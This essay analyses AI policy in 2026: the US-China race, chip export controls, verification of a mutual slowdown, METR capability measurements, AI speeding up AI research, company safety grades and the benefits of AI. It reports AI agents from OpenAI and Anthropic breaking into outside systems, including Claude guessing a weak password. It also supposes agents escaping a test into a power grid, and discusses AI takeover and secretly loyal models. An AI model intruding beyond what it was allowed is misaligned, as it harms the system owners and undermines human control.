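Coordinating the pace is harder. Companies that agree to hold back products may break competition law, even if their motives are good. A government could give them permission or set a common limit itself, but the White House has preferred voluntary promises. Trump opposes slowing the industry, mostly because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

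### Chips, alliances and armies

In July 2025 the White House named its AI strategy "Winning the Race". Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The two governments have kept competing for partners. Brookings titled a July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

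American export controls are more direct, because they limit which advanced chips China can buy, and so how much computing power it has for training AI. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures.

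The export controls clearly show rivalry, but the American government has not put winning above everything else. It still licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before visiting China, and has suggested selling it the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. The government would probably be less flexible if it believed the next two years would decide who rules the world.

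China's behaviour is also hard to interpret. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to make its own, and is probably many years behind. If China were racing to build superintelligence as soon as possible, it should want every good chip it can get, but it might accept worse chips now if it were preparing for a longer contest in which a foreign government could cut off its supply.

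Military competition may push governments harder than commercial competition does. Armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage, analyse intelligence and assess threats, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Software does some of this work far faster than people can. If one army's system can choose a target in two seconds and the other side's officer needs a minute to approve a shot, the slower side has a strong reason to remove the officer, which would leave both armies relying on machines they don't fully trust.

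Bessent says that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. If both governments kept this promise, it would remove some of the pressure to automate. But China's published account was more general and didn't mention limits on weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

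Neither government has explained what the promise requires or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. It could mean that a commander approves each strike, or that a commander approves an operation once and lets software choose a thousand targets. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed more narrowly that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Extending that idea to other military operations is progress, though human control is harder to define there.

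### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI more than they were a year ago. They held a first exchange in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round is planned for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

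United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments later set the meeting for 27 November. It isn't clear whether it took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen the week before that date and promised to cooperate more, so the talks hadn't collapsed by then.

An incident channel between the US and China could be very useful even if neither country slows down. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and enter the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick call explaining what had happened could prevent that, if the officials who answered believed it. The investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the real questions are what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

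Some Chinese commentators want the talks to go further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster, suggests that governments agree on which risks are serious, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and the consequences for failing to report. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

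Bessent also expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. This could make both countries' systems safer without setting either back, and it might reduce hostility, which seems worth doing for its own sake under the race model. But none of these topics involves limits on how powerful AI can become or how quickly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

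### The case for staying ahead

Many people who favour racing accept that it is dangerous, but think losing would be worse. China's government already uses technology to censor its critics and watch its citizens. If it were first to build AI that no other country could resist, it might extend that control far beyond its borders and make it permanent. If the United States stopped alone, it might give up its chance to prevent this and still not make the world any safer.

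A large lead could also allow the leader to be more cautious. In the race model, when everyone knows who is ahead, a leader that doubles its lead can double its safety. A government might therefore restrict a rival's access to chips now so that its own companies have time for testing later. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead has made him more willing to talk to China about AI.

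The same model shows how this strategy could fail. If restrictions double both the lead and the hostility, the leader has no more room for safety than before. Also, even if American companies were two years ahead of China, they would still be competing with each other. Anthropic's new policy, for example, depends on its lead over competitors in general. The national lead would make the world safer only if someone persuaded or forced these companies to use it for safety. People who defend racing as a way to gain time therefore have good reason to support binding rules at home, though many use the race as an argument against rules.

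### Whether the race is partly a story

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that people have exaggerated the contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence. China wants strong AI companies, but he sees little evidence that its leaders have committed to the sprint for superintelligence that many Americans describe. China's public plans have put much more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy.

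Governments have made this mistake before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and the Americans were well ahead. But the fear had helped justify a large American build-up, which gave the Soviets a reason to build more missiles.

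Believing in an AI race could create one, as in Merton's example of two nations that arm because each expects war. Talk of a race is also useful to people who repeat it. A company that wants fewer rules can warn that any delay will help China, and an official can use the same warning to ask for money.

But the story of a race with China may be partly true even if it is useful to the people who tell it. Chinese companies have built very capable models with fewer good chips, and China's leaders might hide any serious attempt to build superintelligence. The low H200 orders fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but they also fit a longer race. His argument is also mostly about states, and OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other even if China had no interest in superintelligence.

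### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take a different approach in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They then argue that this makes racing a bad idea even for a country that cares mainly about its own survival, for three reasons:

1. A rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to sabotage the leader's project, or go to war, before the leader finishes.
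2. A government in a hurry is more likely to build a system that it can't control.
3. Whoever controls a weapon strong enough to defeat every foreign army might also be able to overthrow democracy at home.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to slow down if the other will too, and races only because it can't be sure the other will. Good verification could therefore be enough to solve a trust dilemma.

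To see what their conclusion depends on, suppose the US government values an American victory at 1, a Chinese victory at 0.3 and a disaster at 0.

| United States | China | Chance of disaster | Chance that the US wins if there is no disaster | Value to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 5% | 70% | 0.75 |
| Races | Slows down | 25% | 95% | 0.72 |
| Races | Races | 30% | 80% | 0.60 |
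| Slows down | Races | 20% | 40% | 0.46 |

If China races, the United States should race too, since racing gives it 0.60 and slowing down gives it 0.46. People who favour racing usually emphasise this case, and in this example they are right. But the United States is in a trust dilemma, because if China slows down, the United States does better by slowing down too (0.75) than by racing (0.72).

Now suppose racing alone carries a 10% chance of disaster instead of 25%. The second row is then worth 0.87, so the United States should race whatever China does. A promise from China to slow down would no longer help, however well inspectors could check it. Both governments would slow down only if they faced some additional penalty for racing.

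People who disagree about racing may therefore disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Racing will seem worthwhile to someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved, but self-defeating to someone who thinks it is far from solved. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful. Someone who expects AI to give only a modest advantage can reject the argument, but also has less reason to fear coming second.

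### What a mutual slowdown would need

If the countries are in a trust dilemma, each needs to know that the other has slowed down. This would be hard to check by inspecting software, which people can copy and hide. Most proposals rely on measuring computing power instead, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips that only a few companies make.

Aguirre wants governments to measure computing power in a standard way, make developers report how much they use, and set hard limits on both training and running AI systems. Manufacturers could build some of the controls into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, what they were being used for, and whether anyone had a large hidden supply.

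This might work because inspectors would only have to prevent anyone from secretly gathering a large number of chips, not find every chip. Suppose the countries banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's law. If one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of this size would need roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. Someone with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years.

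The limit would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for the same result halved every year, then by the end of the third year the cheat with 1,000 chips could do the job in about a year. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually affect many ordinary users. They would also have to watch how companies run their models, because a developer can get more out of an existing model by running it with more computing power.

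Inspectors who count chips also reveal how far ahead each side is, and in the race model that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. The knowledge is harmless as long as both sides keep to the agreement, but if the agreement broke down, they might resume racing with a much better idea of how close they were. An agreement would probably need a way to survive small violations, such as a fixed period in which the accused country could let inspectors in.

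Verification would also have to cover the companies, since a government can't promise that its country will slow down without knowing what its own developers are doing. OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it. Embedded evaluators could report a resumption immediately if governments gave them the right to, and could confirm to their foreign counterparts that a pause was real without handing over the model.

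The pledge on military AI would be the hardest to check. An inspector might watch an officer press a button to approve a strike, but the army could later change the software to launch strikes without approval.

Export controls could help with verification at first, because the American government can see from licences where many of the best chips are going. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to know how many chips exist.

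## Is preparation keeping up with AI capabilities?

A slowdown would mainly give society more time to prepare. How much time it needs depends on how quickly AI is improving and how quickly people are getting ready for it. Researchers have much better figures on AI's progress than on people's preparation.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation:

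1. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research.
2. They run the AI model about eight times on each task.
3. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. It will complete 33% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only one hour. That figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

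The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found the same rate for the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the older tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 109 days, so the estimate depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years.

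By early 2026 the test was almost too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in a test, nobody can tell how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

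METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that, in the results, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that models can finish, called the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months, according to the same report. This is faster than the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expected. In January she guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

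Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough check on the trend. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Epoch AI's scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 that Faisal reports. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

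### Why real work looks different

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes, none involve working with other agents, and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job for a week. But these flaws affect the level of the horizon more than its growth, unless AI is improving much faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

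That may be happening. Naam compares the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He calculates that their AI systems' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because it is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at the latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

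OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration*, is more mixed. It estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. They succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for running models (25%).

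METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but they can't easily train it to choose a research direction this way, because success may take years to show.

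### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, past doubling times could understate how fast capabilities will grow. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of whether this was happening at Anthropic, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

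In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate, the company as a whole might work only twice as fast. For example, if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done about 1.8 times as fast.

Other explanations are possible. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, isn't surprised by the result but concedes that public models alone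 don't clearly show a faster rate. The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models Anthropic hasn't released.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes three months and the third 2.25. At that rate, an endless series of ever-shorter doublings would fit into 16 months, so some physical limit would have to stop it. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes five months and the third more than six, and progress slows.

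One METR experiment counts against the explosive version. It used a public contest where volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 each, and the best two gained only about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than people only for budgets up to $3,300 at most. But METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and all six models were older than those it studied at Anthropic. The Anthropic study found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that conclusion either.

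### What a fixed delay costs

Suppose AI can now finish tasks that take a person one work week, and a government needs *d* months to put a new rule into effect. If this time horizon doubles every *T* months, it will be 2^(*d*/*T*) work weeks by the time the rule takes effect.

| Delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
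| 18 months | 2.8 weeks | 5.9 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 36 months | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 1,024 weeks |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after Congress passed it, and the EU's AI Act took more than 36 months to pass. The last figure in the table, about 20 years of work, shouldn't be read as a forecast, since the trend could slow long before reaching it. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

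The table shows why people who disagree about the speed of AI also disagree about whether legislatures are too slow. Cutting the delay from 36 months to 18 shrinks the final horizon by a factor of 32 in the fastest column but by less than 3 in the slowest. Legislators can also reduce the problem without working faster, by writing duties that depend on what a model can do and therefore apply to new models automatically.

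### Who tests the models

Governments have built institutes to test AI, but these are small compared with the companies they test. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside only about $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $5.75 million, more than half of what Congress gave the American institute. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but the difference in resources is still large.

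Testers also need access to AI models, and METR, like the British institute, depends on the companies' permission. METR has only about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and gets most of its money from philanthropists. It accepts no payment from AI companies, but they let it use their models for free.

Anthropic has promised six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with bank examination, where the standards of independence are much stricter. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the November study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development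 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but a government inspector could have seen the same evidence and acted on it without publishing it.

### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure companies' preparation. Reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Another of the areas, "existential safety", covers how well a company is preparing for extreme risks from its own future systems. Scores follow the American grade scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

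| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

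Of the eight companies that had been graded before, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and only Meta got a higher one. If the grades are even roughly right, most companies didn't become better prepared while their models improved greatly.

There are reasons to doubt the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The institute isn't a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. OpenAI's fall is also less informative than xAI's, because its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of another C+.

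The low marks for existential safety are harder to dismiss because they match the companies' record on their own promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

### When a model reaches a threshold

Several companies have published thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. In principle, this lets preparation keep up with capability automatically, because the safeguards are due when the danger appears, but somebody has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

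Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which roughly means AI doubling the pace of progress. In February 2026, the company published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk of such acceleration. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Anthropic published another report in August, and according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version understated how much AI development was speeding up.

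After the November study, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, but it is uncertain from the figures whether it had. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. At the top of METR's interval, the increase would be to well over double. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy.

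So models improved for months while people argued about whether they had reached the threshold, and the company that would have to add safeguards if they had was also the one deciding. A more cautious rule would require the safeguards as soon as the company could no longer show that its models were below the threshold. METR's review suggests that Anthropic couldn't properly show this even in February.

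### Intrusions, software flaws and dangerous DNA

The agent break-ins of 2026 also tested how quickly companies notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that it found on 20 July that they were probably responsible, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. On 30 July, Anthropic announced intrusions by its agents, some dating back to April. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in until the month after discovering it. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's does little good if a company takes weeks to discover the incident.

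Organisations outside the AI industry will also need better defences, and AI can help build them. In August 2025 DARPA, an American defence research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems found 54 planted software flaws and fixed 43 of them, for about $152 per task. AI may well be better at finding and fixing flaws than at most safety work, because a computer can check whether a flaw is real and whether a fix works. A computer can also check whether an attack works, so AI may well be good at attacks too.

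Defenders also have to install the fixes. Suppose a hospital updates its software every 30 days, and each published fix gives attackers a clue about the flaw. If attackers need 20 days to turn the clue into an attack, the hospital is exposed for up to 10 days. If AI reduces this to one day, the hospital is exposed for up to 29, even though the fix came out just as quickly. Some defenders lack even basic protections. Claude got into one system by guessing a weak password.

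Biological defence depends partly on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. In 2025 the Microsoft researcher Bruce Wittmann and his colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then released a fix that caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Optimists hope preparation will go much like this, with researchers finding a weakness and repairing most of it before anyone exploits it.

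Government moved more slowly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the existing American rules on DNA screening within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, the country had a national screening policy by late November 2026. If the change took the full 18 months, AI's time horizon would have doubled five times in that period at its latest rate of growth. Screening also leaves gaps unless sellers in other countries do it too.

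### Challenges that few people are preparing for

Testing institutes and safety grades mostly deal with catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that society should prepare for much more, because AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If events also moved ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Their list of "grand challenges" includes:

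- AI systems taking over
- new weapons of mass destruction
- ways for a small group to seize power
- ways to lock in particular values or institutions
- the rights of AI agents and digital minds
- the ownership of resources in space
- competition that forces people to give up things they value
- damage to people's ability to work out what is true
- missing the benefits of abundance
- problems that nobody has thought of yet

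Governments have done the most about the first two. On three of the others, their policies range from almost nothing to rules that may be hard to change.

**Seizing power.** Every country outlaws coups, but no government seems to have a policy aimed at AI-enabled ones. The American military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. A general who used such weapons to seize power could satisfy that requirement by supplying the judgment himself. The frontier AI laws don't specifically require anyone to test whether a model is secretly loyal to its developer or to a head of state.

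**Digital minds.** No government has a process for finding out whether an AI system has experiences that matter morally. A few American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have nonetheless banned the recognition of AI systems as legal persons. The bans may be sensible for today's systems, and they avoid the danger of digital voters outnumbering human voters. But neither law specifies what evidence would justify changing it, or gives AI systems any protection from mistreatment short of personhood.

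**Space** is the most developed of the three. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that let companies own what they extract there. Lawmakers were thinking of small mining operations. If AI made it possible to build self-expanding factories on asteroids, whoever arrived first could end up owning most of the solar system under the same laws. A UN working group is drafting nonbinding principles on space resources.

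### Preparing as the evidence arrives

A defender of the trajectory claim could say that preparation ought to work this way, because rules written too early often target the wrong problem. Legislators worried about AI in 2019 would hardly have thought of agents escaping from a test, and a detailed law from that year might now be useless. People respond once they see a danger. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew much faster after the attack on Hugging Face.

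This is good evidence that companies can move quickly when they want to, but an increase in effort may not produce an equal increase in safety. At that rate, safety work would double about every ten months, while the time horizon doubles in less than four. Safety work doesn't have to grow as fast as the time horizon, since one good idea could make many models safer, but nobody has shown that its present growth rate is enough.

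AI might close the gap by doing safety research. If it doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, dangerous abilities would arrive sooner, but so would the means of controlling them. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI does not help both equally. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed ones useful. Much capability research consists of raising a score that a computer can check. Some safety research does too, such as finding prompts that make a model misbehave, but deciding whether a test would catch a deceptive model takes judgement. AI may therefore speed up capability research first. A company could partly correct for this by giving its safety researchers a larger share of its computing power.

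To prepare as evidence arrives, people also need to see it. Legislators can't respond to the findings that Anthropic removed from METR's study, even if Anthropic had good reasons for removing them. Naam doubts that superintelligence is close and Cotra fears it might be, but both want companies to release much more data.

Some preparation can't wait for superintelligence. Forethought's summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges, but that others will arrive first. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are also feasible only in advance. Two countries with even chances of building superintelligence first might both prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a gamble on all or nothing. Once one of them knows it has won, it has much less reason to agree to share.

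## Are the benefits arriving, and who receives them?

If AI can bring a century of progress in a decade, the first signs should appear in science, medicine and the amount each worker produces. As of December 2026, the signs are strong in mathematics but much weaker in medicine and the economy. Governments have done little to ensure that most people would share in larger gains.

### Mathematics and an enzyme

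On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one the paper claims. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

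Mathematics does seem to be speeding up, but people outside the field may wait a long time to benefit. Number theory, for instance, had few practical uses until cryptographers began to rely on it in the 1970s.

The best-known claim in biology, Anthropic's September statement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, is harder to assess. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have contributed something useful, but the case provides little evidence of what AI could have discovered without that work.

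### Medicine

AI can propose a drug in months, but the drug then has to go through the same trials as any other. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a usual success rate of 40–65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 had passed, which is about average. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at working out which biological process to target. But with only ten drugs, the true success rate in phase 2 could be from about 12% to 74%.

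Some later results are encouraging. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two much larger phase 3 trials. The pill's discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

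The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from an older and narrower kind of system. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists read the scans. Radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance. It will take years to learn whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

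Chatbots have less evidence behind them. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the study found no statistically significant improvement in how patients felt afterwards. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. Both organisations also wanted the tool to work.

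### More code, slightly more software

Economic gains from AI should appear early in software, because developers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

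The table shows how much each measure rose after developers had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work without supervision.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions for people to use) | 30% |

People still have to review code and decide what to publish, and AI has sped up this work much less than it has sped up writing code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If a product needs code and review in equal measure, with this elasticity, doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both code and review would double output.

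The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. Perhaps many of the extra apps are bad, or people need time to find the good ones.

The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI agents. This saves money without adding an app to any marketplace.

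### Profits and national output

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Eighty percent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. McKinsey classed about 6% as "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant.

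People may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since, so today's users may well be faster, but people's sense of their own speed is still weak evidence of a real gain. Companies may also become more productive without earning more, because competition can force them to pass savings on to customers.

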